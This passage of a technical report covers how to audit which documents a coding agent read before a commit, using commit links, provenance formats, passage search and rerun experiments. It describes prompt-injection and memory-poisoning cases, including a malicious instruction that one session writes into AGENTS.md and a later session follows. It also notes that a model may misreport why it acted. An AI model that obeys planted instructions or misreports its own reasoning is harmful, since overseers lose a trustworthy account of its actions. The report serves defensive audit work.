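The shop's investigators can use Git's `blame` command to find the commit that last changed the certificate setting. To learn what the agent read, they also have to find the run that produced the commit. A run ID and the newest hash of the run's log are enough to link the two, but somebody has to attach them to the commit when it is made.

### Places for the link

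The simplest place is a line at the end of the commit message, which Git calls a trailer:

`Agent-Run: run-5c21 sha256:d4471b90`

The commit's hash covers the message, so the shop can't add the line later without changing the hash, and the line can't contain the hash of its own commit. *Identity-Attributed Commits*, an IETF draft from May 2026, has the developer sign the hash of the commit's files, which doesn't depend on the message.

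A Git note is a short text that Git stores separately and attaches to a commit, so adding one leaves the commit's hash unchanged. But anyone allowed to push notes can also replace them. Developers also have to configure Git to exchange notes with the server, and *Using git notes for AI context* lists the settings.

The shop could instead commit a record file with the code, publish a signed statement that names the commit, or keep a database keyed by the commit's hash. A database makes it easy to control who can read the records, but someone with only a copy of the repository can't use it.

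| Place | Covered by the commit's hash | Included in an ordinary clone | After somebody rewrites the commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the message | Yes | Yes | Usually survives, but a new message for a squashed commit may omit it |
| Git note | No | No | Stays with the old hash unless a tool copies it |
| File in the repository | Yes | Yes | Stays with the code |
| Signed statement | No | Depends on where the shop stores it | Still names the old hash |
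| Outside database | No | No | Still uses the old hash as its key |

The commit and the log should refer to each other. The harness can put the log's newest hash in the commit message, make the commit, and then add the commit's hash to the log as the next record. The commit message and the log each need room for several of these hashes, because one run can produce several commits and one commit can combine several runs with the developer's own edits.

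Developers disagree about whether commits should mention AI. PHP Boy Scout's *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (2026) favors crediting AI in documentation and specifications but not in commits, because the question is whose name goes on the work. PeskyPotato (2026), in *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, prefers a trailer, which programs can read easily, and expects details in a merge request to get lost. A run ID should be acceptable to both, since it points to a log without naming the AI as an author.

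### Rewritten history

Developers often tidy their commits before sharing them. They amend a commit to correct it, rebase it to place it on top of newer work, or squash several commits into one. Each of these operations creates a new commit with a new hash. In the shop's case, the history might look like this:

| Step | Hash of the resulting commit |
|---|---|
| The agent commits its change | `4be0a91c` |
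| The developer amends the message | `a7710f3e` |
| The developer rebases onto the newest main branch | `c93d52b8` |
| The developer squashes it with two later commits | `e05f6d14` |

A note, signed statement or database entry made at the first step still refers to `4be0a91c`. No branch leads to that commit any more, so Git may eventually delete it. The investigators start from the current code, find `e05f6d14`, and see no record for it.

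*Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that repairs such links. Tracybot saves the state of the project just before and just after the agent edits files, using hidden commits that appear on no branch. When the developer commits, a hook links the new commit to these snapshots with a Git note. The hook keeps only the snapshots of files in the commit, so abandoned experiments and private files stay off the server. After an amend or rebase, another hook merges the snapshot chains and attaches a new note to the rewritten commit.

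Tracybot leaves the old hidden references in place when history changes, which is untidy but harmless to an auditor. A bigger problem is that its hooks run on the developer's machine, so they aren't triggered when a hosting site squashes commits on its own server.

Git AI, an open-source Git extension, records in a Git note which lines each agent session wrote. When a developer rewrites history, Git AI writes new notes to match, usually within 5 to 100 milliseconds. For a rebase, according to Git AI's account of version 1.0, it goes through the new commits in order and matches their contents to the earlier attributions. For a squash, it merges the attributions of all the original commits. Known gaps include `git mv`, which renames files, and `git filter-branch`, which rewrites history in bulk.

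Keeping attribution with the right commit is difficult. According to Git AI's *Changelog*, some teams lost attribution under heavy load, and the developers rewrote the code that moves it from one commit to another. They now test that code with random sequences of commit rewrites. In repositories that receive about 1,000 commits an hour, so many machines update the same set of notes that some users' notes never reach the server. Git AI therefore offers an external database, keyed by commit hash, as an alternative to notes.

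An audit trail should also keep the old links. It can log each rewrite with the old hashes, the new hash and the time. The investigators could then go from `e05f6d14` back to `4be0a91c` and its original records. Because of the squash, they would also find two other commits and the documents read before those. They could use Git AI's line ranges to see which session wrote the certificate setting.

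### What existing formats store

Most tools in this area record what an agent wrote. *Agent Trace* (2026), from the company behind the Cursor editor, is an open specification for such records. Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules also back it, according to con/serve's *Git AI*. A record lists the changed files and line ranges, and can name the model and link to the conversation. It has no field for documents the agent read. A team could add the documents' addresses to a list of related resources, but its entries have no field for a hash.

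The link to the commit is optional too, since a valid Agent Trace record needs only a version, an ID, a time and a list of files. The specification lets implementers decide how to handle rebases. It also supports Jujutsu, a version-control system in which each change keeps the same ID when a developer amends or rebases it, as Cursor notes.

Agent Trace can include a hash of the attributed lines, so that a program can find them again after they move. The specification's example, `murmur3:9f2e8a1b`, uses MurmurHash3, a fast hash for finding data that isn't cryptographic. The example hash is only 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. An ordinary computer can find different code with the same hash by trial and error, so a matching hash can't prove that nobody changed the code. Accidental matches are also possible. Among about 77,000 different passages, there is an even chance that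 at least two share a hash. The field accepts any text, so a team could use SHA-256 instead.

Git AI's hooks run after the agent edits a file, writes a file or runs a shell command. Its note contains the line ranges, the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the full session. The documents the agent read may appear in that session, but the note doesn't list them. Albu and colleagues describe Git AI as linking each line to a whole session. Git AI's changelog describes a newer format that links each line to the exact tool call that produced it, which would help an investigator find what the agent read before that call.

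These links can also fail unnoticed. When Copilot's command-line tool, Codex Desktop and Cursor changed or added tool names, Git AI stopped tracking some of the agents' edits until its developers added the new names.

Tracybot stores more of the conversation. It groups each request that changed code with the planning requests before it, the agent's responses and the resulting changes. For Claude Code and Codex, it includes up to five earlier prompts that changed no files. These earlier prompts help when the last one is only "go ahead". However, Albu and colleagues don't describe any record of the files or pages the agent read.

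The IETF draft on verifiable agent conversation records, by Birkholz and colleagues, comes closest to tying a commit to the documents read before it. It defines a format for the whole session, including every tool call and its output, so the text of the shop's documentation page would be in the record as the output of the web tool. The draft defines no hash or address for each document, so a program would have to extract these from the tool calls. Its commit field holds the version at the time of the session, which may be the commit the agent started from rather than the one it produced. An optional part lists the lines the agent wrote, with SHA-256 as the default hash, but nobody has yet tested that part on real sessions.

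| | Agent Trace | Git AI | Tracybot | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Version 0.1.0, still open for comments | Version 1.2, with later updates | Research tool, described in October | Individual draft, version 01 of 31 August |
| Lines written | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Model | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation | Optional link | Link | Prompts and responses | Full session |
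| Documents read | No | At most in the linked session | No | As tool output |
| Hash of each document | No | No | No | No |

Git AI is now part of OpenAI, according to Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production*. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) listed the news on 13 September. OpenAI now supplies Codex users with both the agent and the tool that attributes its code.

### Fields missing from agents' own logs

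A common format can't supply details that an agent never logged. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026), a working copy of the IETF draft from February, compares the logs of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor, using 1,452 sessions from one benchmark.

| Field | Agents whose logs had it |
|---|---|
| Time of each entry | 4 of 5 |
| Session ID | 4 of 5 |
| Name of the model | 4 of 5 |
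| Output of tool calls | 4 of 5 |
| ID for each entry | 3 of 5 |
| ID linking a tool call to its result | 3 of 5 |
| Working folder | 3 of 5 |
| Version of the agent program | 2 of 5 |

Cursor's logs had no times, session IDs, entry IDs, model names or token counts. An investigator with only such a log could not show that the agent read a page before it made a commit. Only Claude Code and Codex recorded the Git branch, and only Codex recorded the repository's address. The agents may have changed their logs since February. Birkholz and colleagues left these counts out of the version of the draft they published later that month.

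### A signed statement for the shop

Since none of the four formats lists documents with their hashes, the shop could write its own statement in the style of in-toto, a framework for signed records of how people and programs produced a piece of software. An in-toto statement has a subject, identified by hash, and a predicate, which contains claims about the subject. SLSA uses the same structure for its build records. In the invented statement below, the subject is the agent's original commit, and each hash is shortened to its first eight characters. A real statement also needs a field for the in-toto format version.

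```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "shop", "digest": {"gitCommit": "4be0a91c"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:shop:documents-read:v1",
  "predicate": {
    "run": "run-5c21",
    "harness": "4.2.1",
    "log": {"sha256": "d4471b90"},
    "documents": [
      {"record": "read-0001", "name": "CLAUDE.md",
       "digest": {"sha256": "0a6c19f2"}},
      {"record": "read-0009", "name": "issue: certificate errors",
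       "digest": {"sha256": "b3f74e58"}},
      {"record": "read-0014", "name": "search snippet 1",
       "digest": {"sha256": "77c05ad3"}},
      {"record": "read-0015", "name": "search snippet 2",
       "digest": {"sha256": "f1928e6b"}},
      {"record": "read-0017", "name": "/v5/upgrade",
       "digest": {"sha256": "51d8e3b7"}}
    ],
    "gaps": ["read-0017: last 1,412 characters not passed to model"]
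  }
}
```

Each hash covers the text that entered the context, so an investigator can use it to check the stored copy. The example assumes that the model provider returned the text of both search snippets. Otherwise, those two entries would have no hash, and the reason would appear in the list of gaps.

The shop signs the finished statement and could register it with a transparency service such as SCITT's. The signature shows who made the statement, so the choice of signer matters. A gateway that stored the requests to the model can confirm all five texts from its own records, but a build server that receives only the commit would have to rely on the harness's record of them.

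The predicate is called "documents read" because the signer can't know whether any of the five documents affected the code. If the shop listed them as build inputs under SLSA, a reader might assume they determined the result.

When the developer squashes the commit, this statement remains true of `4be0a91c`. The shop then needs a second statement that has `e05f6d14` as its subject and names the three original commits.

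### From one document to every commit

Once the investigators know that the page contained bad advice, they need to find every other commit whose run read it. With an index of the read records, they can:

1. Take the hash of the bad text from its stored copy.
2. Find every read record with that hash, and the runs those records belong to.
3. Find the commits that those runs produced.
4. Follow any rewrites to the commits that are in the code today.
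5. Check whether the lines those runs wrote are still there.

Runs with gaps in their logs belong on a separate list, because their agents may have read the page without a record of it. The commits on the main list are only the ones to inspect first, since some of the agents will have read the advice and ignored it.

An exact hash finds only exact copies. Suppose six of the shop's runs read these documents:

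| Run | What the agent read | Hash | Contains the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run-5c21` | The documentation page | `51d8e3b7` | Yes |
| `run-61f0` | The same text a day later | `51d8e3b7` | Yes |
| `run-7a03` | The page with a new date at the top | `9cd20b64` | Yes |
| `run-80be` | The original text on a mirror site, with different spacing | `e7715ca9` | Yes |
| `run-93aa` | An issue into which a colleague pasted the advice | `6b1e470f` | Yes |
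| `run-a2d8` | The page after its maintainers removed the advice | `2f80d3a1` | No |

A search for `51d8e3b7` finds two of the five affected runs. A search for the page's address finds three, but also returns the run that read the corrected page.

Normalising the text before hashing it removes small differences, for example by converting everything to lower case, reducing each run of spaces to one and replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones. The copy on the mirror site then gets the same normalised hash as the original. Removing dates would also catch `run-7a03`, but a rule that removes too much could give the instructions for two versions of a library the same hash. The normalised hash should therefore be an extra search field, stored beside the hash of the unchanged text.

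### Similar text

A program can also measure how much two documents overlap. One method lists every sequence of five consecutive words in each document, then divides the number of sequences they share by the number that appear in either:

`similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|`

Suppose the documentation page has 1,200 words and no repeated five-word sequences. It then has 1,196 such sequences. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so the two versions share 1,191 of their 1,201 distinct sequences, a similarity of 99.2%.

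Comparing every pair of documents in a large store would take too long. A similarity hash speeds this up by giving similar documents similar fingerprints. MinHash, a common type, applies many hash functions to each document's sequences and keeps the smallest result from each function. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals their similarity, so the share of matching results estimates that similarity. A program can use these fingerprints to find likely matches and then compare only those in full.

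Searching by whole-document similarity has a serious weakness, because it can match a document without the bad advice and miss one that contains it. If the bad advice is one 20-word sentence, removing it deletes 24 sequences and creates four new ones. The corrected page is still 97.7% similar to the bad one, so the search returns `run-a2d8`. A 300-word issue that contains the same sentence shares only 16 sequences with the bad page. Its similarity is about 1%, so the search misses `run-93aa`.

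The shop should therefore search for the harmful passage instead of the whole page. A program can calculate what share of the passage's 16 sequences appears in each document.

| Search | Affected runs found, out of five | Unaffected runs returned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | 2 | 0 |
| Address of the page | 3 | 1 |
| Hash with spacing normalised | 3 | 0 |
| Similarity of whole documents | 4 | 1 |
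| Sequences from the passage | 5 | 0 |

The passage search needs either the stored copies or an index of sequences made from them. It still misses advice that somebody has reworded or that appears only in a screenshot.

### Advice that passes from one run to another

An agent can pass bad advice on to later sessions that never opened the original document. In the attack Bao and colleagues staged for their tracing tool AgentLoupe, the first session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, and the second session got it from there.

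A search for the document that misled the first session would find only the first session. To find the second, the investigators have to repeat the search with whatever the first session wrote:

1. Start with the poisoned document.
2. Find every run that read it or a passage from it.
3. Add the files, memory notes, issue comments and sub-agent reports that those runs wrote.
4. Search for runs that read any of these, and continue until no new runs appear.

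When investigators trace the staged attack forward, they add AGENTS.md in the third step and find the second session in the fourth. They can also work backwards from the second session, because the record of the write links AGENTS.md to the first session. Both directions require a record that the second session loaded AGENTS.md, which a log of tool calls alone would not include.

The repeated search can return far too many runs. If the first session also corrected a spelling mistake in the project's main README, nearly every later run will have read something that session wrote. Investigators can shorten the list by adding only passages the session wrote that resemble the poisoned text, but this may miss a reworded version. AgentLoupe's labels don't depend on wording, but they show only that a file came from a particular exchange with the model and that the later session opened it.

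### Whole sessions in the repository

Tracybot stores full prompts and responses in the repository's hidden references, so teammates who fetch them can read why a line exists. Albu and colleagues argue that a summary leaves out the options the developer considered and the reasons for the choice. Git AI, by contrast, keeps sessions out of Git, and its notes link to a copy on the developer's machine, in Git AI's cloud or in a store the developer's company runs.

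Albu and colleagues showed screenshots of Tracybot to 24 people, none of whom had used the tool and most of whom had two years or less of professional experience. Twenty-one rated its grouping of prompts as a clear way to show what the developer intended. Some worried about storage in large repositories, and some worried that employers could use the records to monitor developers.

A repository is a poor place for material that somebody may later need to delete, because every clone has its own copy. In Git AI's team product, only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript, a restriction that would be hard to enforce inside a shared repository. But a link to an outside store stops working if the developer replaces the laptop or the company closes its account.

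For an audit trail, the shop can put the run ID and the session log's hash in the commit, and keep the log and documents in a store with its own access rules. If anyone replaces the log, its hash will no longer match the one in the commit. The shop has to keep the store for as long as it wants to investigate old commits.

### Claims that go out of date

Agents also make claims about the code, for example that all the tests pass, and a later commit can make such a claim obsolete. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) attaches each claim to a hash of the code it covers and of everything that code depends on. When that hash changes, the claim is out of date and somebody has to check it again.

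Assay divides a repository into modules, which are usually folders. It first hashes the files in each module, then combines the result with the hashes of the modules it imports:

`cone(m) = H(files(m) || cone(d_1) || cone(d_2) || ...)`

Here `d_1` and `d_2` are the modules that `m` imports. Modules that import one another share a hash. Suppose the shop's checkout module imports its payments module, and its product catalogue imports neither. When the agent changes the certificate setting in payments, the combined hashes for payments and checkout change. Earlier test results for those two modules are then out of date, but the catalogue's results are still valid.

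Tiwari and colleagues compared Assay's combined hash with two simpler rules on five public repositories, editing four randomly chosen modules each time. A hash of the whole repository marked every claim as out of date. A hash of each module alone missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed rechecking. The combined hash required rechecking 7.9% of claims in FastAPI, where most modules are independent examples, and 81.9% in Gin, which has only seven modules.

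These figures assume that Assay finds all the dependencies. For most languages it searches for them by matching text patterns, which can miss modules that a program loads while it runs. If a missed module changed, a claim that depends on it would wrongly appear current.

Assay saves the command behind each claim, its exit code and a hash of its output, but not the documents an agent read. Tiwari and colleagues suggest extending the method to documentation, so that a description counts as out of date when the code it describes changes. This could flag stale instruction files like those that led agents to obsolete test commands in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment.

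The shop could also apply the idea in reverse by linking a claim about its code to the document that supports it. If the agent said that the certificate setting followed the official documentation, the shop could store that claim with a hash of the passage that gave the advice. A program could then check the page regularly and report when the passage disappeared. Hashing only the passage would prevent alarms every time a date or advertisement changed elsewhere on the page. The first alarm could then have led the shop to the disabled certificate check before anyone noticed it by chance.

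## Testing whether a document influenced the commit

The shop's records can show that the documentation page was in the model's context before the agent turned off certificate checking, which establishes exposure. The page influenced the commit only if having it in context made the agent more likely to make the change.

The evidence for influence, roughly from weakest to strongest, is the order of events, matching text, the agent's own explanation, recorded lineage (links from an output to the inputs available when the agent produced it), and reruns of the task without the document.

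### Order in time and matching text

The order of events can rule a document out. If the agent first opened the page after changing the setting, the page can't have prompted the change. But everything the agent read before the change passes this test, including documents that had nothing to do with payments.

Matching text narrows the list further, especially when the text is unusual. The line that turns off certificate checking is short and common, so finding it both on the page and in the commit is weak evidence that the page influenced the commit. If the commit also repeats a misspelt variable name from the page's example, coincidence is much less likely. Even then, another document could have contained the same example. An agent can also follow a document's advice without copying any of its text.

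*LMLineage* (2026) automates the matching. For each sentence an agent writes, it finds the most similar stretch of words in each input document by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. This requires no access to the model. The method measures only how similar the text is, although the paper is about which input sentences caused which output sentences.

*Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Yu and Cui, 2026) tests how often order and similarity lead to the right source. Yu and Cui set up groups of three to seven coding agents that revised their own programs and copied functions from one another. They planted an unsafe change that let certain requests skip a confirmation step. In each of 158 cases, a method had to identify the agent and version that introduced the change, or report that the change had no outside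 source.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most similar program text | 20.9% |
| Earliest unsafe version | 42.4% |
| Same behaviour when swapped into the audited program | 77.2% |
| Same behaviour, followed back from agent to agent | 96.8% |

Judging by similarity failed partly because agents rewrote the code they copied, and judging by order failed partly because an unrelated agent sometimes made the same mistake earlier. The best method put another agent's version of the function into the audited program and ran the program on a fixed set of inputs. If the program behaved as before on both routine and unsafe requests, the method treated that agent as a possible source and repeated the search from that agent. Yu and Cui had refined the method on these histories, but it also solved all 34 cases in a new set.

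When Yu and Cui removed the source's archive from the 135 cases that had an outside source, the method wrongly identified another agent as the source in 128 of them. If the shop has no record of the document that influenced the commit, its investigators may likewise choose a plausible but wrong one.

Yu and Cui could compare pieces of code by running them, but a documentation page can't be run, so the shop has to test how the agent behaves with and without the page.

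### The agent's own explanation

If somebody asks the shop's agent why it turned off certificate checking, the model writes an answer from a context that contains both the page and the change. "The documentation recommended it" would be a natural answer whether or not the page influenced the change. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so in their design the harness writes the audit records.

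Reasoning the model wrote before the edit is better evidence than an answer it gave a month later, because it at least shows that the page came up at the time. But it can still omit what mattered, and in the experiment by Santos de Moura and colleagues it was a poor guide to the code.

An explanation is most useful as a lead, because it can suggest which document to test first.

People who read the log afterwards face a similar problem. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) points out that reviewers can consistently judge a step defective even when it has no identifiable effect on the outcome. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the step affected the outcome.

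### Recorded lineage and the state-transfer audit study

A lineage record might show that a summary came from twelve earlier messages, one of which contained the documentation page. An investigator can follow such links from the commit back to the page. The links show how the page's advice could have reached the code, but not that it did.

Shah and Kathrotia measured how much these links help find the origin of a fault. They identify eight points at which a harness moves information: taking in a tool's output, assembling the context, compacting it, writing a memory, merging memories, taking an action, rolling back to an earlier state and handing work to a sub-agent. At each point, their software writes a hash-chained record that includes hashes and source labels for the inputs and outputs.

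They tested it on 240 multi-step trajectories. Half were free of faults, and they injected a fault into each of the other 120. There were six kinds of fault, with 20 runs each:

- planted instructions with a forged source label
- user constraints that compaction dropped
- merged memories that lost the limits on their use
- approvals that the agent used again after a rollback
- rollbacks that left old data on the model server
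- sub-agents that broke rules on permissions or untrusted data

A program then worked backwards through the records to find the step that caused the fault.

| Records available | Correct step identified in the 120 faulty runs |
|---|---|
| Full records | 98.3% |
| Without comparisons of text before and after rewriting | 83.3% |
| Without approvals and links to server state | 65.0% |
| Without lineage | 48.3% |
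| Tool logs only | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing of model and tool calls | 10.8% |

The full records also revealed 98.3% of the faults, with no false alarms in the fault-free runs. Standard tracing revealed 23.3% and wrongly flagged 35.0% of those runs. Most of the checks didn't need a model. Simple comparisons of hashes, labels and identifiers found 91.7% of the faults and missed only constraints lost in paraphrasing.

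These results probably overstate how well the system works, because Shah and Kathrotia injected the faults themselves and tested their own middleware, which records the details those faults disturb. They acknowledge that live use needs broader testing. Still, the fall from 98.3% to 48.3% suggests that separate read records would be much less useful to the shop than linked ones. But each faulty run contained a known fault, whereas the shop doesn't yet know whether the page was a cause at all.

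### Weighted links in MemLineage

If a lineage record links each new text to everything in the context, it treats the page that the agent followed and the ones it ignored alike. In MemLineage, their defence for agents' long-term memory, Ouyang and Hou give each link a weight between 0 and 1 to estimate how much the older entry influenced the new one. They describe three ways to set the weights:

- Give every entry in the context a weight of 1.
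- Ask a second model to score each entry's influence.
- Add up the model's attention to each entry. Attention weights are internal numbers that control how much the model draws on one piece of text while processing another.

The first method only records exposure. The second produces another model's opinion, and an entry may contain text designed to manipulate that model. The third requires a model whose internals the operator can inspect, and high attention to a page doesn't prove that removing the page would have changed the output.

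MemLineage uses the weights to decide whether a new memory should inherit a warning label from its sources:

`trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }`

Here `c` is the new memory, `p` is one of its parents, `w` is the weight of the link and `τ` is a threshold. Trust labels run from 0 for the user's own text to 3 for outside content, so a higher label means less trust. The new memory takes the highest label among the parents whose link weight exceeds `τ`.

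The weights can fade as an agent summarises its own summaries. In one of the scripted tests, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later one had 70% of the weight before it:

| Step from the original page | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the link | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the warning disappears at the fifth step because no link is strong enough to count. The system then treats the memory as trusted, although it derives from an untrusted page. A lower threshold would keep the warning but also attach it to more memories that the page barely affected.

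The method also fails if the agent writes a memory without recording its parent. In that test, the harmful action went through. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent, but it also blocked a legitimate instruction directly from the user.

Ouyang and Hou mostly tested with scripted attacks and scores fixed in advance, but they also ran a small test with live models. In that test, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and never took it with MemLineage. This shows that the labels can block an action, but not that the weights measure influence correctly.

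### Running the task again without the document

To measure influence directly, the shop can run the task many times with all the documents and many times with one removed. The effect of document `i` is the difference between two probabilities:

`effect(i) = P(change | all documents) − P(change | document i removed)`

The shop first has to define the change it is looking for. Requiring an identical commit would be too strict, because the agent may write the same workaround in several ways. A simple test could check whether the finished program accepts a false certificate.

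In an illustrative case, the agent turns off certificate checking in 14 of 20 runs with all the documents and in 6 of 20 without the page. The estimated effect is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The 95% interval is:

`0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20)`

This gives a range of roughly 0.12 to 0.68. The page probably made the change more likely, but 20 runs on each side are too few to tell whether its effect was modest or very large. In the six runs where the agent made the change without the page, it must have got the idea elsewhere, perhaps from another document or its training.

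The result shows only a tendency, so the shop can't use it to determine what happened in the original run. If the page never discourages the change, about 57% (0.40 / 0.70) of the runs that made the change with the page would not have made it without it, and the shop can't conclude anything stronger about its own commit from these figures.

A single pair of runs is very weak evidence that a document influenced a commit. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file, found the right numerical tolerance and fixed a bug. In a second run from the same point, it read the documentation instead and failed. The paper uses such pairs to train agents, and warns that one pair does not establish what an individual action contributed.

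Testing every document takes many runs. For an agent that read 40 documents, the shop would need 20 runs with every document in place and 20 more for each document removed, or 820 in total. If none of the documents mattered, about two of the 40 intervals would exclude zero by chance.

Removing half the documents at a time would take fewer runs. If the change becomes rarer, the shop searches the removed half next. Otherwise, it searches the other half. Six rounds are enough to isolate one of 40 documents, so the whole search takes about 140 runs. But with only 20 runs per round, the shop can pick the wrong half by chance, and the method assumes that only one document matters.

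### What to remove, and when

Removing the whole page may test the wrong thing, because the agent might search again and find another page with the same advice, or notice the gap and become more careful. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) similarly argues that researchers who remove a tool usually assume the rest of the agent's environment stays the same, but the tool may be the agent's only view of it. The shop can reduce the problem by replacing the page with a copy that lacks only the sentence about certificates.

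The result also depends on when the deletion happens. Suppose a search snippet led the agent to the page. Deleting the snippet just before the edit changes nothing, because the page is still in the context. But if the shop deletes it before the agent chooses a page to open, the agent may never see the advice. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) calls the effect of the late deletion direct and that of the early deletion total, and notes that a step can have almost no direct effect but a large total one.

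Deleting the page from the conversation after the agent has edited the payment settings can also create an impossible situation, in which a file has changed for no apparent reason. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the total effect by starting the new run before the event, or by changing the history and the files together.

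*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the rerun test to search agents. It deletes one of ten documents from a list of search results, keeps everything before that point and lets the agent continue. The paper attributes any later difference to the deleted document. That holds only if the agent would have repeated itself exactly with the document still in the list, but models often produce different output from the same input.

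*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a placebo. It replays a recorded run up to a chosen step and checks that every tool output matches the original byte for byte. It then continues the run five times with a different action at that step and five times with the original action. The second set is the placebo, which measures how often the outcome changes merely because the agent started again.

The shop's 20 runs with all the documents serve the same purpose, so they must all be new. The original run can't be one of them, since the shop chose to investigate it because it contained the change.

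### Two documents with the same advice

One of the shop's search snippets may have quoted the advice from the documentation page. Removing either one then leaves the other in the context, and both appear harmless:

| Documents removed | Runs that turned off certificate checking |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 |
| The page | 14 of 20 |
| The snippet | 14 of 20 |
| Both | 4 of 20 |

In these invented results, each document scores zero by itself, but removing both lowers the rate from 0.70 to 0.20. So the shop should group documents that contain the same passage and remove each group together. The passage search that finds other affected commits can also find these groups.

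The shop can divide the joint effect with Shapley values, a method from game theory. A document's Shapley value is the difference it makes when added, averaged over every possible order of adding the documents. The page raises the rate by 0.50 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.25, and so is the snippet's. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a system that uses Shapley values to detect such overlaps between events in an agent's run. The number of combinations doubles with each extra document, so an exact calculation for 40 documents is infeasible.

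One document's effect can also depend on another document. If the agent turns off the check only when the colleague's issue reports certificate errors and the page suggests a workaround, removing either one prevents the change. Each document's score then equals the full effect, so the two scores add up to more than the effect of removing both.

### Why reruns need stored copies

The shop can't run this test with the current web page, because it no longer contains the advice. The agent would read the corrected version in both sets of runs, and the test would show no effect. A stored copy lets the harness give the agent the text it read in October. The shop also needs the repository as it was before the run, the issue and snippets as the agent received them, the tool descriptions, and the versions of the harness and model.

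Even a complete set of copies may lack documents that a rerun needs, because the agent may take a different route. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and let it continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28.1% of pairs, and the pages it reached had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The forced change made some divergence inevitable, but the result shows how soon a rerun can leave the recorded path.

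A coding agent that departs from its original steps may request a page that nobody stored. The harness can then fetch the live page, which may have changed, or return an error, which may alter what the agent does. The shop should record these requests and report the results with and without the affected runs.

Once a vendor retires the original model, the shop can only test another one, and the result will show how that model responds to the page. Updates to the harness often change its instructions or tools, which can also alter the outcome. The shop should therefore keep the old harness and run the test soon after an incident.

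The shop can first rerun the task with nothing removed to check how faithful its setup is. If the setup almost never reproduces the run that led to the original commit, it may be missing something important. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* calls for researchers to measure and report how well such reruns agree with the original, and found that none of the earlier studies it compares had done so.

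### ContextCite and its successors

Some methods estimate influence without running the whole task again. *ContextCite* (2024) was an early one, designed for a model that answers a question from a given text. It starts with the response the model has already written and calculates how probable that response is:

`p(R | C, Q)`

`R` is the response, `C` the context and `Q` the question. The method removes random parts of the context, recalculates the probability of the response each time, and fits a simple linear model to estimate how much each part contributed. This takes less compute than a rerun because the model scores an existing response instead of writing a new one. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it examines one response at a time, while an agent may make hundreds of choices before a commit.

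*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) extends the idea to agents. It first tracks how the probability of an action changes as the conversation grows, which points to the messages that mattered most. It then removes individual sentences from those messages to see which sentences support the action.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on agents' logs. Its benchmark has 1,396 questions, such as which policy justified an action or where a booking number came from. Many companies use models whose internals they can't inspect, so Liu and colleagues ran the methods on small open models that stood in for the agent's own. Their new method measures how sensitive the stand-in's choice is to each piece of text, and favours text relevant to the question.

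| Method | Correct source ranked first | Correct source in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 37% to 42% | 59% to 64% |
| Removing one part at a time | 32% to 45% | 56% to 68% |
| New method | 38% to 57% | 81% to 87% |

The ranges cover three stand-in models. With one of them, both older methods ranked the correct source first more often than the new method. A full system combining all three found the source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the best leading model Liu and colleagues tried.

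The logs came from customer service, banking and similar tasks, not from coding. Annotators labeled the correct source from the visible log, and Liu and colleagues distinguish that source from the cause of the model's choice. A high score therefore shows agreement with the annotators.

Such a method could still save the shop money by choosing which documents to test. With a shortlist of five, the rerun test needs 120 runs instead of 820. If the benchmark's results carried over to coding, then in about one case in six the shortlist would omit the source that annotators would have chosen.

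### Do agents follow their instruction files?

Researchers can use instruction files to study influence on a large scale, because the files contain explicit instructions for the agent and their history is in Git. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) linked 676 versions of these files to 10,763 commits. After removing unsuitable files and commits, they analysed 621 versions and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 repositories.

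A language model extracted instructions whose results would be visible in the code, such as a rule on naming files. Another model wrote a small program to check each one. Many instructions were excluded because they had no reliable program or because no commit touched the relevant type of file, leaving 2,053.

On average, commits complied with an instruction 59.8% of the time, but agents followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Some of this split comes from small samples, since half the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, but it remained when Voria and colleagues considered only instructions with at least five. Average compliance was higher for rules about how to write the code (63.6%) than for rules about testing (49.2%).

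Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the checking programs and found that only 71.3% correctly implemented the instruction. Some treated an example in the file as a strict requirement, which would make compliance look too low. Many reported success when they found nothing to check, which would make compliance look too high if the filter missed such commits.

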